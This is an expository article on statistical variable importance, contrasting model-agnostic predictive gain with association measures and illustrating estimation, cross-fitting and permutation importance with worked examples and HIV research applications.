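# Variable importance as predictive gain, and how it differs from estimating an association

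## Prediction functions, performance scores and population quantities

Variable importance is a family of statistical measures of how much a variable matters for an outcome. Researchers use them to decide, for example, which laboratory tests are worth their cost or which parts of a virus to study further. A variable can matter in the sense that predictions get worse without it, or in the sense that the outcome varies with it among people who are otherwise alike. These two kinds of importance are calculated differently, and the results can disagree.

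In an oral glucose tolerance test, a person who has fasted drinks a sugar solution, and a laboratory measures their blood glucose two hours later. A reading of 200 mg/dL or more falls in the diabetic range. The test is slow, so predicting its result from easier measurements would help. In *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?*, Zhang, Ma and Zhu (2026) used data on 5,287 participants in a US health survey to test whether blood markers improve the prediction beyond 13 easily collected variables such as age, waist circumference and family history. They scored markers by how much they narrowed the interval around the prediction that contains 90% of outcomes. Fasting glucose cut the half-width of that interval by roughly 10 mg/dL among older and heavier participants, but by little among young adults of normal weight. They found no statistically significant narrowing from insulin and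 blood fats together.

A doctor could also use the same data to ask how much the risk of diabetes rises with the marker among people of the same age, weight and family history. The answer is a slope or a difference in risk, with a sign and units. The gain in prediction does not show the direction of the association, since a marker that goes with lower risk can improve predictions as much as one that goes with higher risk. Zhang and colleagues also warn that statistical association need not imply predictive utility, so even a clear slope does not guarantee useful predictions.

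### The best prediction under squared error

Let Y be the outcome, A the variable of interest (here, the marker) and L the other covariates. A covariate, also called a feature or simply a variable, is any measured quantity that helps to predict or explain the outcome. A prediction function f takes a person's covariates and returns a guess at Y. Two functions will come up constantly:

- mu(A,L) = E(Y|A,L), the average outcome among people who share the same values of A and L;
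- m(L) = E(Y|L), the average outcome among people who share the same L, whatever their marker.

If Y equals 1 for people with the disease and 0 for everyone else, these averages are risks.

To compare prediction functions we need a score. Squared-error loss is the squared gap between outcome and prediction, averaged over the population. For any f that uses A and L,

E[(Y - f(A,L))^2] = E[(Y - mu(A,L))^2] + E[(mu(A,L) - f(A,L))^2].

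The proof expands the square of Y - f = (Y - mu) + (mu - f), which gives the two terms on the right plus a cross term, 2(Y - mu)(mu - f). Among people with the same A and L, mu - f is constant and Y - mu averages zero, so the cross term averages zero. The only remaining term that depends on f is the average of (mu - f)^2, which is never negative and is zero when f equals mu. Therefore no function of A and L can have a lower mean squared error than the conditional mean mu(A,L). By the same argument, no function of L alone can have a lower mean squared error than m(L).

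R-squared is one minus the ratio of this loss to the variance of Y. Predicting the overall mean for everyone scores 0, perfect prediction scores 1, and a function that does worse than the overall mean scores below 0. R-squared is a predictiveness measure, which is a score for a prediction function in a population, with larger values being better. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) call the function with the best possible score the oracle prediction function, because finding it exactly would require knowing the whole population. They show that the oracle for several other common scores is also the conditional mean or a simple transformation of it. This is convenient because many standard machine learning algorithms are designed to estimate the conditional mean.

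Suppose everyone has the same L, but half have a high marker and a 30% risk of disease, while the other half have a low marker and a 10% risk. Without the marker, the best prediction is 0.20 for everyone, and the expected squared error is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. With the marker, the error is 0.21 in the high group and 0.09 in the low group, or 0.15 on average, so R-squared rises from 0 to 0.01/0.16, about 0.06. The high group's risk is 20 percentage points higher than the low group's, or three times as large. The marker would probably seem weak to someone who saw only the R-squared but strong to someone who saw only the risks.

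### Estimands, estimators and fitted models

Everything in that example describes a population. In practice an analyst has only a sample, so it helps to distinguish three things. The estimand is the population quantity that an analysis aims to estimate, such as the average two-hour glucose of all US adults. An estimator is a rule for estimating it from a sample, such as taking the sample average. A fitted model is a prediction function that an algorithm produces from a particular sample.

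The distinction is easy to miss when the estimand is more complicated than an average. For example, if one analyst estimates mu(A,L) with a linear regression and another uses a neural network, they will probably report different values for its R-squared. But both are estimating the same quantity, and one estimate may be closer to it than the other.

Many analysts pick a model, often after trying several, and report one of its coefficients. Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021) object in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions* that the meaning of the reported number then depends on which model the analyst selected. They recommend choosing the estimand first and defining it without reference to any model, which also makes it possible to specify the analysis before collecting the data. Williamson (2019) applies this reasoning to variable importance in his dissertation,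 *A unified approach to model-agnostic variable importance*. Simple models are easy to interpret but may be wrong, while flexible algorithms predict well but do not directly reveal how the outcome relates to the covariates. If the quantity of interest is defined separately from the model, an analyst can use a flexible algorithm only to estimate it.

### Importance from a regression and importance from an algorithm

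Older measures of importance mostly lack this separation. Linear regression, which models the outcome as a weighted sum of the covariates, was long the standard tool. The weight on A, its coefficient, depends on the units of A, so analysts often divide it by its standard error to get the t-statistic. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes the absolute value of the t-statistic as a natural choice for linear models, but a less useful one when a variable enters the model in several terms, such as A and A^2. A more basic problem is that the t-statistic measures the strength of the evidence more than the size of any population quantity. If a variable's coefficient is nonzero, its t-statistic roughly doubles when the sample size quadruples.

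The other regression-based practice is to compare R-squared values. Williamson (2022), in *Inference for model-agnostic variable importance*, describes fitting a regression with all covariates, fitting another without A, and subtracting the second R-squared from the first. This comes much closer to measuring predictive worth, but it still relies on the linear model. Suppose Y equals A^2 plus noise, and A is distributed symmetrically around zero. The best-fitting straight line is then flat, so the coefficient and the change in R-squared are both zero in the population, even though A predicts Y well.

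Machine learning methods removed the need to assume a linear relationship but brought a different difficulty. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The observations that a tree did not use, called its "out-of-bag" sample, can be used to test it. *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* (2019) formally defines permutation importance as the increase in a tree's squared error on its out-of-bag sample when the values of A are shuffled among those observations, averaged over all trees. *Theoretical Properties of Multivariate Random Forest in Feature Selection* (2026) explains that an influential variable produces a larger increase because shuffling breaks its link with the outcome.

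The resulting number is specific to one forest. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) distinguishes the population version of permutation importance, which depends only on the joint distribution of covariates and outcome, from the version computed on data, which also depends strongly on the algorithm. For example, a marker might raise risk in men and lower it equally in women. If each tree in a forest can make only one split, no split on the marker separates high risk from low risk, so the forest hardly uses it, and shuffling its values barely changes the forest's predictions. A forest with deeper trees could predict much better by combining the marker with sex.

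Williamson calls importance within a given algorithm extrinsic, and importance for the best possible algorithm intrinsic. Extrinsic importance is the right measure for auditing which inputs drive the predictions of a model already in use, while a clinic deciding whether to order a blood test needs intrinsic importance.

### Nuisance functions, influence functions and cross-fitting

Intrinsic importance is a single number, but estimating it requires estimates of whole functions, such as mu(A,L) and m(L). A nuisance function is one that an analyst must estimate to get at the estimand but has no interest in for its own sake. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, give an example from an online job platform, where economists wanted to know how a task's pay relates to the time it takes to fill. Tasks also differ in type and complexity,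 partly in ways that only their text descriptions capture. The economists had to account for how those features relate to the filling time, although they cared only about pay. In the marker example, E(A|L), the average marker level among people with the same L, is often a nuisance function.

Flexible algorithms can estimate nuisance functions without assuming linear relationships, but their errors carry over into the final estimate. Ahrens and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Regularization bias arises because algorithms introduce some bias to reduce variance. Overfitting bias arises when an analyst uses the same observations to fit the nuisance functions and compute the estimate. Corrections based on influence functions reduce regularization bias, and cross-fitting reduces overfitting bias.

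An influence function measures how much an estimand would change if one observation received slightly more weight (Fisher and Kennedy, 2018, *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*). For a population mean, it is y - E(Y), so if the average glucose is 120, a person with a reading of 180 has an influence of +60. To correct an initial estimate, one computes the influence of every observation as if that estimate were right, and adds the average influence to the estimate. If the initial estimate of the mean is 110 and the sample average is 118, the average influence is +8 and the corrected estimate is 118, as it would be for any other initial estimate.

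For more complicated estimands the correction is only approximate, but the remaining error typically involves squares or products of the nuisance errors, which are much smaller than the errors themselves. With 10,000 people, sampling error is on the order of 0.01 standard deviations. A nuisance error of 0.05 would be about five times that size, but its square, 0.0025, would be only about a quarter of it. Influence functions also provide standard errors, because the error of a corrected estimator is approximately the average influence of the observations in the sample. The standard error is therefore the standard deviation of those influences divided by the square root of the sample size.

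Overfitting is still a problem. Suppose that two-hour glucose has a variance of 400 and that some marker is unrelated to it. The best prediction rule based on this marker ignores it and has an R-squared of 0. A very flexible rule might instead predict that each person will have the same outcome as the person in the training data with the closest marker value. On the training data, each person's closest match is themselves (assuming no ties), so the error is zero and R-squared is 1. An analyst who looked only at the training data would therefore conclude that the marker explains all the variance in glucose. For a new person, however, the rule returns the outcome of an unrelated person. The difference between two unrelated outcomes has a variance of 400 + 400 = 800, so R-squared is 1 - 800/400 = -1.

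Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data into, say, five folds. The analyst fits the prediction functions on four folds, evaluates them on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. Everyone's data contribute to both fitting and evaluation, but no function is evaluated on the people it was fitted to. Cross-fitting does not improve a poor prediction rule. The score of -1 accurately measures the closest-match rule's performance, but the marker's true value is 0. Getting close to that value also requires an algorithm that learns well.

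Overfitting can also make the influence-function correction ineffective, because the correction often relies on prediction errors. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a paper on estimating treatment effects, notes that errors computed on the training data may be too small to provide the intended correction. With the closest-match rule, these errors would all be zero, so there would be no correction.

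Estimates can be badly biased without cross-fitting. Ahrens and colleagues simulated an instrumental-variable analysis, which estimates a variable's effect using only the part of its variation that certain outside factors predict. They used 1,000 observations and 200 such factors, only six of which had any predictive value, and set the true effect to zero. With boosted trees, a flexible algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, the estimates without cross-fitting were off by 0.37 on average, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average error was -0.02 and the intervals contained the true value 95.9% of the time.

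### Three estimands for one marker

These tools work for many estimands, so the analyst still has to choose one. One option is how much worse the best possible predictions become when they can no longer use the marker. Another is the Shapley value, which averages a variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables could be added, so that overlapping markers share the credit for what they jointly contribute. The third is an association parameter, which has a sign and units and summarises how the outcome varies with the marker among people with the same L. Assumption-lean inference defines this parameter so that it keeps a stated meaning even when the regression model is wrong.

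## Importance as the predictive performance lost without a variable

Williamson and colleagues define the importance of A as the performance that predictions lose when they can no longer use it, provided that they are the best possible predictions both with A and without it. The definition has four steps:

1. Choose a predictiveness measure V, and write V(f) for the score of a prediction function f.
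2. Find the oracle's score, which is the highest that any function of A and L can reach.
3. Find the highest score that a function can reach if it must ignore A, meaning that it returns the same prediction for any two people with the same L.
4. Subtract the score without A from the score with A.

The result is the predictive gain from A. It is never negative, because a function of A and L need not depend on A. The functions allowed in step 2 therefore include all those allowed in step 3, so the best score in step 2 must be at least as high.

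A can also be a group of variables, in which case step 3 rules out functions that use any member of the group. Grouping helps when the members carry the same information. Suppose a laboratory reports one blood marker in two units. Predictive performance doesn't fall if only one of the numbers is dropped, so each has a gain of zero. The gain for the two as a group is the performance lost without the marker.

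Under squared error, the gain has a simple formula. The identity that showed mu(A,L) to be the best prediction with A also applies to m(L), the best prediction without it, so

E[(Y - m(L))^2] = E[(Y - mu(A,L))^2] + E[(mu(A,L) - m(L))^2].

Losing A therefore increases the expected squared error by Delta = E[(mu(A,L) - m(L))^2], the average squared change in the best prediction when A becomes available. The gain in R-squared is Delta divided by the variance of Y.

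V can also score treatment decisions instead of predictions. Williamson and colleagues let f be a rule for deciding who gets a treatment and V(f) be the average outcome if everyone were treated according to the rule. The gain from a marker is then how much the average outcome improves when the rule can use the marker. Estimating this gain requires causal assumptions, since nobody observes how a patient would have fared under the other treatment.

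### Four measures applied to a coin

Williamson and colleagues work through four common measures. R-squared suits any numerical outcome, and the other three are for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. Writing p for P(Y=1), they are:

- R-squared: V(f) = 1 - E[(Y - f)^2] / Var(Y).
- Deviance: V(f) = 1 - E[Y log f + (1 - Y) log(1 - f)] / [p log p + (1 - p) log(1 - p)]. A function that predicts p for everyone scores 0, and one that assigns probability 1 to whatever happens scores 1.
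- Accuracy: V(f) = P(Y = f), where f must answer 0 or 1.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve: the probability that a random person with Y = 1 has a higher value of f than a random person with Y = 0.

The conditional mean is the oracle for R-squared, deviance and AUC. For accuracy, the oracle predicts 1 when the conditional mean is above one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose A is a fair coin flip and there are no other covariates. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.6 after tails and 0.9 after heads, so it is 0.75 overall.

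| Measure | Best score without A | Best score with A | Predictive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R-squared | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Deviance | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The gain in accuracy is zero because the best guess is 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. For R-squared, seeing the coin moves the best prediction from 0.75 to either 0.60 or 0.90, a change of 0.15 each way. Delta is therefore 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, and dividing it by the outcome's variance of 0.1875 gives 0.12. For deviance, the average negative log of the probability given to the actual outcome falls from 0.562 to 0.499, a reduction of 11%.

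AUC takes slightly more work. Heads came up for 60% of the people with Y = 1 but only 20% of those with Y = 0. If we draw one person from each group, the person with Y = 1 has the higher predicted risk with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.44. Counting ties as half, which is the usual convention, gives 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. (The formula in Williamson and colleagues omits ties, which makes no difference when no two people have the same predicted risk.)

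### How interpretable and how model-agnostic the gain is

This definition is useful because it expresses importance in units of performance and does not depend on an algorithm, so analysts using different algorithms can estimate the same quantity. A gain of 0.05 in accuracy means five more correct classifications per 100 people, which a clinic can weigh against the price of a test. That comparison would be much harder with a regression coefficient or the number of times a random forest splits on a variable.

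Both claims are right, but the number still depends on several choices, including the measure of predictive performance. For example, a second variable B might predict the same outcome as the coin. One person in ten has B, and their probability that Y = 1 is 0.40, compared with about 0.79 for everyone else, which keeps the overall probability at 0.75. Knowing B changes the best guess for the people who have it, so B has an accuracy gain of 0.02. Its gain in R-squared is about 0.07. B therefore ranks above the coin by accuracy but below it by R-squared. Even when two measures give the same ranking, the ratio between the gains can differ. In one simulated population that Williamson and colleagues use, the more important of two variables has 1.7 times the other's gain in accuracy (0.236 against 0.136) but 2.1 times the other's gain in AUC (0.221 against 0.105).

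This objection is weak if the analyst has a particular use in mind. The coin is useless to someone who must guess 0 or 1 and considers both kinds of error equally bad, but someone who acts only when the risk exceeds 80% should look at it every time. Williamson and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the analyst for this reason, and they say that context determines whether a gain is large enough to matter. Still, a variable's predictive importance depends on what the prediction is used for.

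The value also depends on the population. If the coin came up heads only one time in ten, with the same risks of 0.6 and 0.9, its gain in R-squared would fall from 0.12 to about 0.03. Knowing that a person got heads would be just as informative, but fewer people would get heads.

Finally, the gain from A depends on which other covariates are available. If L contains an exact copy of A, the gain is zero. Adding covariates can also raise the gain. The marker with opposite effects in men and women may have no gain on its own but a large one once L includes sex. The gain is "model-agnostic" in that it does not depend on a fitted model, but a reported gain means little unless the measure, population and covariates are also stated.

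### Leaving a variable out of a fitted model

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which Lei and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes a similar comparison between fitted models. The analyst trains an algorithm on all covariates, trains it again without A, and compares the two models' errors on new observations. Retraining lets the algorithm make up for the loss of A as well as it can, so LOCO is closer to the predictive gain than permutation importance is. But unlike the predictive gain, LOCO is an extrinsic measure, because it describes two particular fitted models.

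In practice the two might still give similar answers. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out when this happens. They study a version of LOCO that Gan, Zheng and Allen proposed in 2022, which avoids retraining the algorithm for every variable:

1. Draw many "minipatches", which are random subsets of both the observations and the covariates, and fit the algorithm to each.
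2. For each person, average the predictions of all the fits that did not use that person's data. This is the full prediction.
3. Average again, using only those fits that did not use A either. This is the reduced prediction.
4. Subtract the squared error of the full prediction from that of the reduced prediction, and average the result over everyone in the sample.

The same collection of fits serves for every variable, since the analyst only has to change which of them go into the reduced prediction.

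To compare this with the predictive gain, let f(A,L) be the fitted full prediction function and g(L) the fitted reduced one. Hold both fixed and evaluate them on new people from the population. The squared-error identity applies to each:

E[(Y - f)^2] = E[(Y - mu)^2] + E[(mu - f)^2]

E[(Y - g)^2] = E[(Y - m)^2] + E[(m - g)^2].

The extrinsic importance of A is the error of g minus the error of f. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

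extrinsic importance = Delta + E[(m - g)^2] - E[(mu - f)^2].

The gap between the extrinsic and intrinsic values is therefore the squared estimation error of the reduced function minus that of the full function. A looks less important than it is if the full function is the worse fit, and more important if the reduced function is. Extrinsic importance can be negative. Agreement between the two values is weak evidence of a good fit, because the errors of two equally bad fits would cancel out.

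Zhao and Williamson prove that the gap becomes negligible next to sampling error if both estimation errors shrink faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the sample size. The squares of these errors then shrink faster than n^(-1/2), the scale of sampling error. Under some further conditions, the minipatch estimator and the standard estimator of the predictive gain then have the same distribution in large samples. The exact identity holds only for squared-error loss, and for other losses Zhao and Williamson have to assume that the corresponding gap is small.

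### How close the two come in simulations

Zhao and Williamson simulated 200 datasets, each with 1,000 observations and 60 independent covariates. Only two covariates affected the binary outcome, which followed a logistic regression model. The predictive gain from either one was 0.0710 on the squared-error scale. The table shows the average estimates for one of them and, in brackets, the percentage of 95% confidence intervals that contained 0.0710. The "extrinsic value" is an approximation they computed for each algorithm from large test samples.

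| Algorithm | Extrinsic value | Minipatch estimate | Estimate of predictive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0692 (92.0%) | 0.0720 (88.0%) |
| Linear regression | 0.0571 | 0.0588 (58.5%) | 0.0619 (90.0%) |
| Random forest, strongest settings | 0.0690 | 0.0540 (8.0%) | 0.0592 (57.5%), default settings |
| Random forest, weakest settings | 0.0612 | 0.0363 (0%) | not run |

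With logistic regression, which is the correct model here, all the values are close to one another. Linear regression is the wrong model for a 0-or-1 outcome, and its extrinsic value is 0.0139 lower than the predictive gain. By the identity, the full model's squared estimation error is larger than the reduced model's by that amount. The minipatch estimate is close to the extrinsic value and well below the intrinsic value, as expected if it measures how the linear model uses the variable.

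The random forests did worse than this account predicts. The minipatch estimates were far below even the extrinsic values for the same forests, and at most 11% of the intervals contained those values. (This is a rough check, because Zhao and Williamson compared every dataset with one fixed value, although the extrinsic value differs slightly from dataset to dataset.)

Estimates of the predictive gain also varied with the algorithm. They were 13% too low with linear regression and 17% too low with random forests. Linear regression still achieved 90% coverage, but only because its intervals were about three times as wide as the minipatch intervals.

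A second simulation used overlapping groups of variables, with 500 datasets of 2,000 observations, 800 covariates and 14 groups each. Groups 1, 2 and 3 contained all 120 predictive covariates. One block of these belonged to all three groups, and each pair of groups shared a further block. Both methods detected these three groups in every dataset, meaning that the confidence intervals lay entirely above zero. However, the minipatch method gave each of the three an average importance of 0.0801, while the estimated predictive gains were between 0.0522 and 0.0537.

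The difference comes from how the minipatch method handles overlap. To leave out group 1, it discards every fit that used any member of group 1. Groups 2 and 3 share members with group 1, so the remaining fits used none of the three groups and had no predictive covariates. The standard estimator instead retrains without group 1, and the retrained model can still use the block that groups 2 and 3 share. The minipatch estimate is therefore the same for all three groups and closer to their joint importance.

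The 11 groups with no predictive covariates had slightly negative minipatch estimates, between -0.0050 and -0.0024. This is probably because each minipatch used only five of the 14 groups, so minipatches that omitted a useless group were more likely to include a useful one, and their predictions were a little better.

### Which HIV strains resist the antibody VRC01

VRC01 is an antibody that neutralises most strains of HIV in the laboratory. Two large trials tested whether infusions of it prevent infection, and their investigators planned to check whether protection depended on the genetic sequence of the virus. Testing thousands of sequence features would leave little statistical power for each one, so the investigators needed a shortlist. Magaret, Benkeser and colleagues (2019) built one in *Prediction of VRC01 neutralization sensitivity by HIV-1 gp160 sequence features*, using the features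 that best predict whether VRC01 neutralises a virus.

They used 611 pseudoviruses, laboratory-made viruses that carry the outer protein of a real strain. For each one, a database recorded the protein sequence and the IC50, the concentration of VRC01 that neutralises half of the virus. About 16% were resistant, meaning that no concentration tested in the assay neutralised half of the virus. Most of the roughly 800 sequence features record whether a particular amino acid is present at a given position. They also specified 13 groups of features in advance, such as the sites where VRC01 attaches (its "binding footprint") and the sites where the virus attaches to CD4, the receptor through which it enters human cells.

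Magaret and colleagues split the viruses into two halves, and models trained on one half predicted resistance in the other with an average AUC of 0.868. They measured importance by the difference in R-squared. The two binding-site groups ranked as the most important for both resistance and log IC50.

Estimates for single features were much less clear. For predicting resistance, the top feature was the amino acid arginine at position 456, with an estimated gain of 0.045 (standard error 0.030, 95% interval about -0.01 to 0.10). Most of the other features on the shortlist had estimates within about 0.01 of zero and standard errors of about 0.027. Yet all the shortlisted features were clearly associated with resistance in regressions that adjusted only for geographic region, with a p-value of about 10^(-41) for arginine at position 456. A likely explanation is that many features contain the same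 information, so removing one of them barely reduces predictive performance. Consistent with this, a simple model with the seven top-ranked features predicted resistance about as well as one with 80 features.

The estimates for the IC50 itself look stronger but may be misleading. Arginine at position 456 had a gain of 0.131, with a standard error of 0.024. But the feature that ranked 768th had a gain of 0.103, and it is hard to believe that hundreds of features each add a tenth of the variance when the best models explained only about a third of it in total. Given the identity above, one possible cause is that the reduced models fitted worse than the full model for reasons unrelated to the omitted feature, which would inflate every gain by the same amount. The differences between features would then be more informative than the gains themselves.

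The main sequence analysis of the trials focuses on the shortlist of top-ranked features, which reduces the correction needed for multiple testing, according to *Application of the SLAPNAP statistical learning tool to broadly neutralizing antibody HIV prevention research*.

Williamson and colleagues analysed the same viruses using accuracy and AUC. Their outcome was whether the IC50 was below 1 microgram per millilitre, because the trials had found VRC01 to be effective mainly against very sensitive viruses. They estimated how much each group adds to prediction from geographic region alone. On AUC, the evidence was strongest for the CD4 binding sites and the VRC01 footprint, with p-values of 7 × 10^(-9) and 8 × 10^(-9). The p-values were also far below 0.0038, the threshold corrected for testing 13 groups, for exposed sites on the surface of the protein, sites that vary together with the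 footprint, and sites where sugars attach. Accuracy and AUC ranked the groups similarly but gave very different gains and p-values.

A supplementary analysis instead measured how much each group adds to all the other features. Only the VRC01 footprint passed the threshold, with a p-value of 6 × 10^(-4), and only on AUC. This analysis also used the earlier definition of resistance as its outcome, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, a drop of this kind is expected when groups overlap, and it shows how much a claim of importance can depend on the covariates already in the model.

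Zhao and Williamson reanalyzed the data in 2026 to compare the minipatch method with the standard estimator. They used logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, and measured importance by squared error. They also counted geography as a fourteenth group. Both methods placed the VRC01 footprint, the CD4 binding sites and the exposed surface sites among the most important groups. The minipatch method also gave a high value to a group of sugar-attachment sites related to VRC01, and its 90% intervals were generally narrower, so more of them excluded zero.

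The narrower intervals are not evidence of greater precision about the predictive gain, since they rarely contained it in some of the simulations. The groups in these data also overlap, so the minipatch estimate for one group can include the importance of others that share a site with it. Within the VRC01 footprint, the methods agreed less about individual features than they had about groups. Several features at positions 463, 465 and 466 appeared near the top of both lists, but many of the standard intervals included zero. Zhao and Williamson conclude that the groups give a more stable picture than the individual features.

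### Outcomes that take time to occur

In many medical studies the outcome is the time until an event, but some participants leave, or the study ends, before they have the event. Their event times are "right-censored", meaning we know only that the event had not happened by the end of follow-up, so we cannot score a prediction for these people by comparing it directly with the outcome.

*Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) keeps the definition of predictive gain but uses measures suited to event times. One example is AUC at 24 months, the probability that a random person who had the event within 24 months has a higher risk score than a random person who did not. Estimating this from censored data relies on the assumption that event time and censoring time are independent among people with the same covariates. An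 analyst must therefore record covariates that predict dropout, even those of no interest as predictors. Some people of every type must also remain in the study up to the chosen time. The estimator is more complicated than the version for fully observed outcomes because it needs models of both event times and censoring times.

The C-index, a popular measure, causes a deeper problem. It is the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event earlier also has the higher risk score. Wolock and colleagues point out that for some populations no function satisfies the condition they use to identify an oracle for it. They instead maximise an approximation numerically, which worked well in their simulations. It remains unclear when a best possible predictor exists, and the predictive gain is only as well defined as the two oracles it compares.

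They applied the method to HVTN 702, a trial of an HIV vaccine in South Africa that found no protective effect. Future trials need participants at high risk of infection, so knowing which questions and tests identify them is useful. The analysis covered 5,384 people, of whom about 5% were diagnosed with HIV. Sex produced the largest gain in AUC over a model that used only geography, with p-values of 0.005, 0.012 and 0.004 at 18, 24 and 30 months. This is unsurprising, since women acquired HIV at a rate of 4.3 per 100 person-years, compared with 1.3 for men.

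These results also show that importance depends on the population. Sex was the most important variable in the whole trial, but it has no predictive gain among women or among men. Among men, sexual behaviour had the largest estimated gain. Wolock and colleagues estimated that adding it to all the other variables raised AUC at 18 months by about 0.1 and the C-index by about 0.15 (p = 0.010 for the C-index), but the confidence intervals were wide because there were only 37 diagnoses among men. Among women, all the estimated gains were small.

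### Excluding a variable and permuting it

Wolock and colleagues also compare the predictive gain with a population version of permutation importance. The predictive gain is the performance lost when A is excluded and the oracle changes from mu(A,L) to m(L). Permutation importance keeps mu(A,L) but replaces each person's A with the value from another person chosen at random.

They state that under squared error the two are equal when A and L are independent. That is true if we average a person's predictions over all the values that A might take and then score the average, because averaging turns mu(A,L) into m(L). If we score each shuffled prediction directly, as standard permutation importance does, the increase in error is twice as large. In the coin example, the mean squared error is 0.165 with the coin and 0.1875 without it, an increase of 0.0225. If we keep the predictions of 0.6 and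 0.9 but assign them according to someone else's coin, the error is 0.21, an increase of 0.045. The increase doubles because the shuffled predictions lose the information in the person's own coin and also contain irrelevant variation from the other person's. The factor of two applies to every variable that is independent of the rest, so it does not change how those variables rank against each other.

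The difference matters more when variables are correlated. Suppose Y equals A plus noise, and L is a nearly exact copy of A. Excluding A reduces predictive performance by almost nothing, because L can take its place, but permuting A reduces it greatly, because mu(A,L) depends on A and stays fixed. Permutation also creates combinations of A and L that rarely or never occur, so there is little data for fitting a model's predictions at those combinations.

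Wolock and colleagues compared exclusion and permutation in simulated survival data with four variables, using random forests for both. One variable had no effect on the outcome, so its true importance was zero under either definition. They varied its correlation with a variable that did affect the outcome and counted how often each method correctly ranked the unimportant variable last. Exclusion did so more often as the sample grew from 500 to 3,000, whatever the correlation. Permutation did equally well when the two variables were uncorrelated, but at a correlation of 0.9 it did not improve with more data.

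## Estimating and testing the predictive gain with machine learning

The predictive gain compares two oracle prediction functions, and an analyst knows neither of them. The standard estimator puts a machine learning fit in the place of each:

1. Divide the sample at random into folds, for example five.
2. Hold out one fold and use the others to fit two prediction functions, one with all the covariates and one without A.
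3. Score both functions on the held-out fold.
4. Subtract the score without A from the score with A.
5. Do the same for every other fold, and average the differences to get the estimated gain.
6. Calculate each person's contribution to the estimate, and divide the standard deviation of these contributions by the square root of the sample size. This is the standard error. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

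When the gain is measured in accuracy, a person contributes 1 if only the function with A classifies them correctly, -1 if only the function without A does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 90 contribute 1 and 40 contribute -1. The estimated gain is the mean contribution, 0.05. The contributions have a standard deviation of 0.36, so the standard error is 0.011 and the confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.07. When the gain is measured in squared error, a person contributes the squared error of the function without A minus that of the function with A.

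The analyst can use any algorithm in step 2. Williamson and colleagues often use the Super Learner, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of several algorithms and chooses the weights by cross-validation. This makes it less likely that one badly chosen algorithm makes the estimate poor.

### Why the estimate needs no bias correction

An estimate that relies on flexible fits usually inherits their bias, so many estimators include an influence-function correction. For example, suppose an analyst estimates the average of mu(a,L) at a fixed marker value a by averaging a fitted function's predictions at that value. If all those predictions are 0.05 too high, the estimate is also 0.05 too high.

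The procedure above has no such step because the oracle is the function with the highest score, and small changes near a maximum make very little difference to the score. Under R-squared, using f instead of the oracle lowers the score by exactly E[(f - mu)^2]/Var(Y), so a fit that is off by 0.05 standard deviations of Y lowers it by only 0.0025.

Williamson and colleagues turn this into a proof by splitting the error of an estimated score into three parts. Write f0 for the oracle and f for the fitted function. Then

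score of f in the sample - score of f0 in the population

= [score of f0 in the sample - score of f0 in the population]

+ [score of f in the population - score of f0 in the population]

+ remainder.

The first bracket would remain even if the analyst knew the oracle, because a sample never matches the population exactly. It behaves like an average of n independent contributions, so it is approximately normal and shrinks at the rate n^(-1/2). The second bracket comes from using an imperfect fit. It is proportional to the square of the fit's error, so it becomes negligible relative to the first if the fit's error shrinks faster than n^(-1/4).

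The remainder is the gap between the sample and population scores of the fitted function, minus the same gap for the oracle. It can be large if the analyst scores a function on the data used to fit it, since overfitting makes the sample score too good. Without cross-fitting, the proof has to assume a limit on the algorithm's complexity, which many machine learning methods may exceed. Cross-fitting makes the remainder negligible without that assumption, as long as the fitted function approaches the oracle.

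The same argument applies to the function without A, and the gain is the difference between the two scores. In large samples, the estimator therefore behaves as if the two conditional means were known, as Williamson notes. It is also efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples unless it relies on further assumptions about the population.

The analyst therefore doesn't need to correct for errors in the prediction functions, but some scores also depend on other unknown functions. Suppose the measure is accuracy and some people's outcomes are missing. Williamson and colleagues start with each person's estimated probability of being classified correctly. For people whose outcome is known, they add the difference between the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and that probability, divided by the estimated chance that someone with the same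 covariates has a known outcome. If that chance is one half, the difference counts double, because the person also represents someone similar whose outcome is missing. This works only if missingness is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same covariates. Scores for treatment rules need a similar correction.

### When the fits learn too slowly

A correctly specified linear regression easily meets the n^(-1/4) requirement, because it converges at the much faster rate n^(-1/2). Flexible algorithms assume less but converge more slowly, especially with many covariates, so they may not meet it. If all we know about a function of d covariates is that it has s derivatives, the best rate that any algorithm can guarantee is n^(-s/(2s+d)). This is faster than n^(-1/4) only if s is greater than d/2. With a blood marker and 13 other covariates, d is 14, so the function would need more than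 seven derivatives.

Real problems may be easier than this. If only a few covariates matter, or their effects simply add up, an algorithm that exploits that structure can learn much faster. But the analyst can't tell from a single dataset how fast an algorithm's error would shrink as the sample grew, and so has to assume that it shrinks fast enough. This assumption is most doubtful when there are many covariates, few observations and no reason to expect a simple structure. Zhao and Williamson's simulation illustrates the risk, since its random forests gave estimates that were too low and intervals that often missed the true gain.

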